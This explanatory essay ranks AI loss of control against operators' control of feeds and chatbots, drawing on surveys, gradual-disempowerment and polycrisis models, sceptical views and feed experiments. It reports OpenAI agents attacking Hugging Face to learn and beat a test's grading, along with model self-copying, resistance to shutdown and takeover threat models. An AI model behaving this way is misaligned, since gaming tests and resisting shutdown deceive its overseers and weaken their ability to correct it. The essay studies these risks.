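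SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. It also covers interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative and that they include too many safety staff. These statements show that some people who know the systems well take extinction seriously. They include no matching estimate for control of information, so they support ranking loss of control as the more serious danger only if one already thinks extinction outweighs the harm that control of information could do.

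### Objections and replies

Many critics complain that the argument depends on systems nobody has built. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses the scenarios as "sci-fi" and says they help AI companies recruit. Even Coxon concedes that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

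One reply is that a chess player can know that a grandmaster will beat her without knowing which moves he will make. The analogy works if the AI system is better at every part of the contest, but intelligence may not give such an advantage in the physical world. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an engineered virus would most likely fail, because its parts must come together in the right order and conditions. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that a much smarter system might trick a human into building and releasing one. His answer explains how a system without hands could get a virus built, but it does not address Xing's doubt that the virus would work.

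A better reply to Khlaaf is that researchers can test some of the premises now. They can check whether a model resists shutdown or copies itself, both of which the *Singapore Consensus* treats as relevant evidence. The results could raise or lower confidence in Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. No safe experiment can settle the fifth, so complete proof would come only after the catastrophe had happened.

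Another objection is that an AI system's goals may stay limited. A system that learns to book a flight and then stop has little reason to take over a power station, and training on human writing and feedback may teach it ordinary restraint as well as language. This is plausible, and the calculation with random goals doesn't refute it. Still, even a narrow task can give a system reasons to overstep. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they were mainly trying to learn how the test graded them and beat it, according to the investigation that SMARTmania describes. The incident counts against the idea that narrow goals are automatically safe, but it is weak evidence for a drive towards lasting power, because winning a test is a limited aim.

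Operators may also have reasons to set broader goals. An instruction such as "make this company grow" has no natural stopping point, and a system that can follow it is very valuable. The objection therefore holds only if bounded goals remain the norm even where open-ended ones are more profitable.

The most direct objection to this ranking is that the owners of such systems may be the likelier danger. CityNews reports that many AI researchers worry less about AI agents deciding to end humanity than about people using AI to wipe out their adversaries. If developers learn to make powerful systems obey, they solve misalignment but could make this misuse more dangerous, because whoever gives the orders gains enormous power.

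The usual reply to worries about owners abusing AI is that an owner can abuse a system only while it obeys him. If the techniques for controlling AI fall behind its capabilities, the owner will be among the first to lose power. Owners who compete for power also have reasons to take less care over safety. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Yoshua Bengio, who favours slowing the most advanced work, describes both the US-China race and the competition between companies as struggles for dominance. The reply is convincing for future systems that could resist their owners, but it does not apply to present-day feeds and chatbots, which operators already control well enough to slant.

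Which danger is more serious therefore depends partly on whether control techniques keep pace with AI capabilities. If they do, the AI system's owner is the greater worry, and otherwise the system itself is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that there is a third possibility, in which humans lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

### How AI researchers rank the two dangers

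AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the December 2024 survey, which the project published in September 2026. Besides asking about extinction, AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the shares of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Share |
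|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI helps to manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | 46% |

The order at the top was much the same in the 2023 edition, with false information at 86%, manipulation at 79% and authoritarian use at 73%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

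More researchers are concerned about information than about misaligned AI, but these percentages don't measure how bad they think each outcome would be. A researcher could reasonably call deepfakes an extreme concern because they are almost certain to do harm, and still think loss of control would be far worse. In the same survey, 51% gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited responded, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

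Extinction comes up even less often when researchers name their own worries. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in an open question, while 8.8% mentioned misinformation. Both shares are small, and people tend to answer an open question with whatever they have been reading or working on lately.

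The gap narrows when experts judge severity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm within five years without additional precautions. The average was 18% for power centralisation, about 17% for misalignment and 13% for false information. The margins of error are several points wide, so the first two are effectively tied. The highest rating on the scale was "catastrophic", which includes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide, so an expert who thought misalignment might kill everyone could not rate it any higher.

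If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040, compared with the 5% chance of mass death from AI by 2050. Both forecasts cover more than the dangers compared here, since democracies can fail without anyone controlling their information, and people could deliberately use AI to kill on that scale. If the forecasts are still roughly informative, political breakdown is several times more likely than AI catastrophe but much less deadly, so two people who accept both numbers can rank the dangers differently.

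## The case for gradual breakdown without a ruler or a takeover

A company that slants its chatbot and an AI system that escapes its company would each gain power at other people's expense. Some researchers think institutions could fail without any such winner. In their accounts, people and organisations adopt AI for their own reasons, the resulting harms make one another worse, and eventually elections, courts or markets stop working. Nobody intends the breakdown, although some of the harms, such as cyberattacks, are deliberate.

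### Accumulation in four stages

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two routes to existential catastrophe, by which she means human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived. She compares this second route to climate change, where individual emissions seem minor but together can do irreversible damage.

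The accumulative process has four stages, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical bank. The initial disturbance is an AI news summary that wrongly says the bank is about to fail. The error then spreads through connected systems as other chatbots repeat it and trading programs sell the bank's shares. Amplification begins when worried customers withdraw their money and accurate reports of the withdrawals frighten more customers. The last stage is a sudden transition, in which the bank runs out of cash and closes, although it was sound that morning. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that something similar could happen to a whole society, with disturbances from many AI systems spreading between its economy, politics and armed forces.

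A calculation, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows why the last stage can come without much warning. Let *r* be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. As long as *r* is below 1, a single failure leads on average to 1/(1 − *r*) failures in total, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. Once *r* rises above 1, failures can multiply until there is little left to fail. If *r* rose from 0.5 to 0.9 over twenty years, a society would have longer disruptions but would recover from each one, and its leaders might think they were coping. A further increase of just over 0.1 would take *r* above 1 and matter far more than the earlier increase of 0.4.

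The hypothesis therefore depends on whether *r* would ever get that high. Kasirzadeh gives reasons it might rise, such as closer links between systems and a declining ability to correct errors, but she does not measure it. She says researchers still need to develop and test dynamic models of these feedbacks and find warning signs of an approaching threshold.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" in an imagined 2040, when personal AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company. In this scenario, deepfakes and false stories have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Propaganda used to be much the same for everyone, but AI assistants can now pressure each person continually and adjust to their reactions, with each successful manipulation making the next one easier.

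People also lose their usual ways of checking what is true. Forged documents look just like genuine ones, so newspapers, archives and experts can no longer settle disputes. People can't trust private messages either, because an AI system can convincingly imitate a friend or relative. Many people keep their opinions to themselves because they assume someone is watching.

Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. The divisive stories people have absorbed over the years turn them against one another and hinder efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

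In this scenario, bad information prevents recovery from a collapse that has other causes. The blackout and the crash would happen even if people could still trust official instructions, but governments would then have a better chance of repairing the damage. Bad information therefore fits Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's idea of an existential risk factor well. The scenario still involves powerful actors, since somebody organises the cyberattack and a handful of technology companies own most of the advanced AI.

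The claim that the collapse would be permanent is the hardest to believe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, schools reopened and trade resumed, so it gives little support to the idea of a collapse without recovery. Close connections can also help with repairs, since regions that still have power can send engineers and food to those without it.

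### A polycrisis that starts with nobody in charge

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides the argument that AI could cause a polycrisis into three claims, so that a reader can accept one and reject another.

HARMS is the claim that AI will do damage in several distinct ways. Bales's examples include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, accidents in critical infrastructure and unemployment. This is the easiest claim to accept, although some of the harms are mostly still to come. Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

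INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together will do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Bales's main reason is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Emergencies use up staff and money, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to help fix public problems. People who disagree about what is happening will find it hard to decide together what to do.

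An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a country's hospital computers, which costs £100 million a week, and engineers need two weeks to restore them. The attack costs £200 million. If a wave of fake health messages at another time costs £50 million, the two harms total £250 million. Now suppose both happen at once, and some of the fake messages look like instructions to hospital staff. Nobody knows which orders are genuine, and the repairs take six weeks. The attack now costs £600 million, and the total is £650 million. The interaction has added £400 million to the £250 million the two harms would have cost separately.

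CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined damage will be great enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three ways this might happen. Power could become extremely concentrated. Competing companies and governments could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that humans no longer direct society, while the systems pursue easily measured targets such as GDP. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too weakened to stop them.

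Bales assumes at the outset that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. His model is therefore a rival to those of writers who fear concentrated control, because in it serious damage can occur without a few operators controlling what everyone reads. But he assumes the absence of a dominant actor only at the start. Disinformation might prevent a country from agreeing on a law against monopolies, and a few companies could then gain the dominance that was missing at first. In the Apex AI story, the company's own products keep the public quiet, whereas in a polycrisis the public might already be too confused to object to an equally ambitious company, regardless of who caused the confusion.

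The model has a similar link to AI takeover. If a few people or companies held most of the power, an AI system would have fewer opponents to defeat. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because power there was more concentrated. An AI system might therefore need less ability to take over a country in crisis than a healthy one.

Bales compares his method to the way NASA studies how a space mission could fail, without needing proof that any particular failure will happen. He concentrates on the worst outcomes and leaves aside possible benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks. He can therefore use his model to show that a polycrisis deserves attention, but not to estimate how likely one is.

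### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to breakdown that need not involve a visible crisis. They argue that institutions serve people both because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work and cooperation. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply would weaken that dependence in several parts of society at once.

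About 60% of American GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people have money to spend, and most of them earn it by working. If AI did most of the work, a larger share of income would go to others, and companies would shift production towards what those others want. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty might lose its customers to a competitor that used AI instead.

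Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. AI systems can now write and recommend material, and they may eventually form much of its audience too, so a harmful idea might survive with far fewer human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their texts became training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

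Governments, too, have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Stead and Hobbs point out that this need limits what rulers can do. It also gave governments reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies with a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less reason to listen to its citizens. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it has also kept taxing its workers.

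The usual remedies may move the problem somewhere else. If people lose their jobs, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People can then buy food, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. If the state restricts AI-written books and broadcasts to protect the public, it gains more control over what people read and hear, which could lead to capture. A country that limits AI to preserve its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that do not.

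Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't notice and stop this because companies that profit from automation will have more money to influence laws and public opinion, and more favourable laws will then bring them more money. People might also have little to complain about for a long time. In the milder version, which the researchers call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks.

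This argument is most convincing if AI can replace nearly all human work, but institutions could weaken earlier. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) describes seven ways this could happen without full automation or misaligned models. It treats an institution as a loop that receives messages from the public, makes a decision and explains it so that the public can respond.

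A public consultation shows how the loop can break. Suppose the agency checks every sender's identity and every letter is honest. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knew and cared about the subject. Once AI assistants write most of the letters, that sign is much less reliable, and there may be more letters than the staff can read. The agency then misunderstands the public even though nobody has lied to it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven problems are already visible to some degree. Their mechanism makes gradual institutional damage more plausible, but an overloaded agency can still hire staff or change its procedures, so it is far from permanent disempowerment.

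### Evidence from social media

The risk of gradual breakdown would be easier to assess if researchers could show that many small effects of AI add up to serious harm. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, look for clues in research on social media. They argue that safety work often concentrates on catastrophic events and individual answers, and overlooks harm that develops through repeated use. For example, someone who has just had an argument may ask an assistant whether other people can be trusted. One sympathetic reply does no harm, but a hundred might make it harder for the person to consider another view.

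Li and colleagues' paper contains no new data and relies on earlier studies. Brady and colleagues found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. This is a feedback loop, although the researchers measured what people wrote, not how angry they felt. Beyens and colleagues found that social media use was associated with higher wellbeing in some adolescents, lower wellbeing in others and little or no difference in the rest, so an average can hide harm to a minority.

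Two of the cited studies deal with chatbots directly. Ibrahim and colleagues reported that three weeks of using a sycophantic AI, one that agrees too readily with its user, made contact with other people less satisfying. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found that the assignment did not significantly affect the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

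Li and colleagues suspect that feedback could be stronger with chatbots than with feeds. A chatbot can write a new reply for each user, remember earlier conversations and advise the same person on work, money and relationships. Harmful patterns are also harder for outsiders to see in private conversations than in public posts. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that repeated use is generally harmful.

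All four studies concern individuals, so for accumulative breakdown to occur, some further process would have to turn changes in users into failures of institutions such as courts or elections. If a chatbot makes some people more suspicious and others less so, for instance, the effects on an election might largely cancel out. The social media research therefore supports the idea of feedback in Kasirzadeh's third stage, but it provides little evidence about whether a society has a threshold or how close the society might be to it.

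### A society that fights back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He focuses on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues, and argues that they include only feedback that increases the danger and leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it. In the bank example, a government guarantee might calm the customers and end the run.

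People also decide what a new technology means to them, form movements and fight over it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and creative workers have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may organise better, since many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls its economy more tightly. He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of extremely advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before such AI exists.

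Jedlička's critique widens the range of possible futures without showing which are likely. Resistance could prevent a breakdown, but it could also become violent and hasten it. He accepts that the authorities might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events might follow a gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out.

The objection is strong against Kasirzadeh but slightly overstated, because she does mention resistance. Citizens oppose surveillance and governments respond with more of it, and riots follow the blackout. She also allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse. But in her 2040 scenario resistance only makes matters worse, and no election, strike or law reverses any of the main trends. In terms of the earlier calculation, she explains what might push *r* up but says much less about what people would do to bring it down.

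Jedlička does not examine Bales's model, which already includes conflict, such as coup attempts by people who feel shut out of the elite. Bales also recognises that harms can sometimes offset each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. In the hospital example, the fake messages might alarm officials into setting up a secure line to every hospital. If this cut the repairs to one week, the two harms together would cost £150 million, less than their separate total of £250 million. Bales expects harmful interactions to dominate because he has chosen to study the worst scenarios. That is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it is no reason to think harmful interactions are more common.

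Kulveit and colleagues have the best answer, because they explain why AI might weaken strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution. A strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grows. But their answer depends on the order of events. If millions of people lost their jobs while soldiers, police officers and tax officials were still human, the unemployed could resist much as earlier generations did. Disempowerment would become irreversible only if governments automated their security forces before the public turned against them, or if people stayed comfortable enough not to object until it was too late.

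## The case that institutions will withstand both

The strikers and protesters in Jedlička's account react to damage AI has already done. Other sceptics doubt that AI will do that much damage, because organisations adopt technology slowly, voters ignore most of what campaigns tell them, and powerful people guard their positions. Some of these sceptics see serious threats to democracy but don't think AI is the main one.

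### AI at the speed of organisations

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They describe this as the median outcome and don't give it a probability.

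Their forecast treats invention, innovation and diffusion as separate stages. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns it into a product, and diffusion is the slow process in which people and organisations adopt the product and adapt to it. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives programming as an example. Language models were the invention, and AI code editors were the product. Individuals then began making simple apps with these editors, and highly personalised software might come later.

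A hospital could buy a scan-reading model tomorrow, but it would still have to test the model on its own patients, connect it to its records, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for a missed tumour. These steps take time, and a better model next year would not shorten most of them.

The view of AI as normal technology doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who came to favour the view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform, so they are not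 claiming that today's institutions will cope as they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will soon improve itself without people. AI systems have advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but when Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. *At a glance* describes this as early evidence from two case studies. The rejections count against the claim that AI can already replace researchers, but two cases are a weak basis for predicting what next year's models can do. AI could also speed up research greatly while people still choose the questions.

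In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that slow diffusion is a limited defence, since an attacker does not have to wait for a hospital or a ministry to reorganise. For deliberate misuse, their argument depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. They want governments to invest in resilience but admit that governments have been reluctant to.

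Slow adoption offers limited protection against the operator of a chatbot already in use, because an edited system prompt could reach all of the chatbot's users the same day. It protects better against deeper kinds of dependence, such as courts relying on AI summaries, because those require an institution to change how it works.

### Crises short of a takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will adapt their work to prevent loss of control over AI. They imagine a world with much more advanced AI in which a growing share of human jobs consists of controlling it. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually defined, incoherent. If they are wrong about the takeoff, there may be no time for those jobs to develop.

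Other sceptics responded to the warnings from AI company staff in September 2026. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* expects AI to cause crises, including cyberattacks that could cost lives, but not the end of civilisation. It points out that companies preparing to sell shares have a reason to make their products sound all-powerful. That motive is a good reason to look for evidence beyond the companies' own statements, but it explains less about Coxon, who had just resigned from one of them.

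Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for a careful look at the actual paths to catastrophe. Its two authors claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental disaster, and they find that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. In their view, the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed little sign of acting of their own volition, though software can do terrible damage without volition. Carlsmith's six premises already supply some of the detail they ask for. Both articles also assume that a crisis will not grow into something worse, which Kasirzadeh and Bales dispute.

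### Little appetite for false stories

One argument that people exaggerate the danger from AI misinformation is that demand for it is limited. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) consider the fears that generative AI will create more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader. They point out that false stories were already plentiful, cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users read most of them. These users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they could already find as much misinformation as they wanted. Because attention is limited, extra false stories mostly compete for the same readers.

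Better fakes face a similar obstacle, since most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see them. AI can also help journalists. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to gain more readership than reliable news. If someone reads 99 reliable articles and one misleading one, a 1% increase in reliable reading adds about one article, so misleading reading would have to double to add as much.

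Tailored messages still have to reach people and change their minds. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reports that campaigning seems to achieve little, although the 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion. Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly. Simon and Altay argue that party loyalty, identity and social circumstances matter much more than campaigning, and that people usually adjust their views only a little when they learn something new.

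This is strong evidence against the idea that a flood of fakes will sway voters en masse, but weaker evidence about chatbots. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots would befriend people and then mislead them as speculation, and noted that language models had no direct information about their users. Assistants now remember conversations and read their users' email. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is also paying attention already, which largely removes the difficulty of reaching an audience. The *Nature* study that Faddoul cites also suggests that chatbots can persuade some voters. Simon and Altay considered relationships between people and AI in 2025 and still concluded that others had overestimated AI's influence on elections.

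Low demand for falsehood also does little to restrain an operator, who can leave out true stories that readers would have wanted. Most of the evidence in the 2023 article comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and Simon, Altay and Mercier say they cannot rule out a larger effect elsewhere.

### The elections of 2024

The 2024 elections let researchers check the predictions against events. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI collected by the magazine *WIRED* and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one to greet voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

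For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar material would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI-generated ones. In an Indian cheap fake, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

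According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, AI did not drive the false narratives about immigrants eating pets and the government's hurricane relief, two of the main ones before the American vote. The best-known AI fake, a call in President Biden's voice telling people in New Hampshire not to vote, took 20 minutes and $1 to make. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges. But PolitiFact quotes a researcher who thinks deepfakes were quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

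Such reviews can detect public fakes that somebody noticed and reported. They are much less suited to finding private conversations or a slanted ranking, and a fake that fooled everyone would not be in the database. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many entries may be missing, though another list with a longer collection period had only 133. Counting deceptive fakes can also overlook other harm, such as a cartoon that humiliates a candidate even though everyone knows it is artificial. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks, and that AI has adversarial uses besides deception.

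Small effects are hard to detect by any method. A random survey of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and reducing that to half a point requires more than 38,000 respondents. But if half a point of the vote shifts from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by a full point, which would decide a very close race. The reviews give good grounds for concluding that the catastrophe predicted for 2024 did not happen, but they cannot show that AI made no difference. They also cover a year when far fewer people used chatbots than in 2026.

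Simon and Altay also think the focus on AI distracts people from voter disenfranchisement, intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists. This complicates the case for resilience, because if they are right, AI may be a minor cause of democratic decline in countries whose institutions are failing anyway.

### Rivals who would lose

Even effective AI persuasion would not put one group in charge if its rivals had it too. As one objection to restricting access to AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the core techniques are well known, that rival states can match the best models within months, and that downloadable models are at most a few months behind. If they are right, a company hoping to dominate through better technology would have to turn a short lead into lasting power.

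How much a lead of a few months matters depends on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. 80,000 Hours, despite its concern about power concentration, lists reasons it might not. The feedback from automated research could be weak, or important abilities such as persuasion could have a low ceiling. If developers gained more by letting models work longer on each question than by very expensive training, more companies might compete at the frontier.

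Those who hold power today are another obstacle. A company that tried to take over a country's politics would threaten its competitors, politicians, news organisations and voters, nearly all of whom would have reasons to resist. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups and that regulators might redistribute the gains from automation. It adds that someone who suspected an AI system of having its own goals might hesitate to use it in a coup, because it could turn on him. Fear of losing control could therefore discourage some attempts to concentrate power.

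These restraints work only if people can tell what is happening, and epistemic interference would weaken that ability. Rivals may also prefer a bargain to a fight. For instance, a government could leave a company's monopoly alone in return for favourable coverage. Open models also spread capability more easily than they spread an audience. A newspaper can download a model nearly as good as ChatGPT in an afternoon, but doing so would not bring it a billion users. Dispersed power is therefore more likely to restrain a company that wins by having the best AI than one that already has most of the public's attention.

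### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

AI might also strengthen institutions by helping people discover what is true. The best-known evidence is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a study in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

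A 20% reduction would take someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 100, so a typical participant became less certain without giving up the theory. Lasting changes of that size are still unusual, and they show that facts can influence people who seem beyond persuasion. But the researchers had told the chatbot to argue against the theories, and an operator could give it other instructions. The result therefore weakens the sceptics' own claim that persuasion is very difficult. People who distrust institutions also may not seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them, which would limit the benefit.

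An article by the research organisation Forethought explains why such tools could matter beyond individual conversations. It describes possible software that traces a claim to its source, shows how often a speaker has been right, or highlights misleading rhetoric. People with good tools and information find it easier to recognise and choose better ones, so quality can improve over time. It can also decline, because people with bad tools may not notice what is wrong with them.

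AI adds another feedback loop, because what models write becomes training data for later models. Suppose a false claim appears in 1% of new texts on a subject. If each generation of models repeated it 20% more often than the last, it would appear in about 2.5% after five generations. If each repeated it 20% less often, it would appear in about 0.3%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a modest difference in accuracy could grow.

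Forethought also describes forces that would slow a decline. Deceiving a whole society has always taken many willing helpers, people stop trusting sources that mislead them, and contact with other countries or with physical facts limits how wrong people can be. AI could weaken the first force by replacing the helpers. People could also develop new habits of checking more slowly than AI changes what they read. Narayanan and Kapoor are reassured by how slowly people and organisations change, but billions of people already use feeds and chatbots, so the same slowness would delay the defence there.

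## How far control of feeds and chatbots changes opinions

How much people need such a defence depends on how far a feed or chatbot can change their opinions. Writers who rank control of information first assume that it can change opinions on a large scale, while the campaign research that Simon and Altay rely on suggests that most voters hardly change their minds. Since 2023, researchers have tested this directly in several large randomised experiments. In most of them opinions shifted, with effects ranging from barely measurable to more than ten points on a 100-point scale. Where researchers followed up with participants later, much of the shift had faded.

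### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, the social network X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice, run without the company's cooperation. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Nearly 5,000 people completed the final survey.

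About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed. In this group of 1,206, the people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed on the chronological one. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. About 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed.

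Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. The switchers moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on this index. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from being more conservative than 50% of users to being more conservative than about 55%. Given the margin of error, the true effect could plausibly be as small as a third of this estimate or nearly twice as large.

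Switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between supporters of the two parties. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such loyalties may take much longer to change than the seven weeks of the experiment, but its data cannot show whether they do. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. This pattern looks more like people hardening in views they already leaned towards than changing sides, though the sample was too small to be sure about such subgroups.

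The researchers recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see on each feed. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Its posts had nearly five times as many likes on average.

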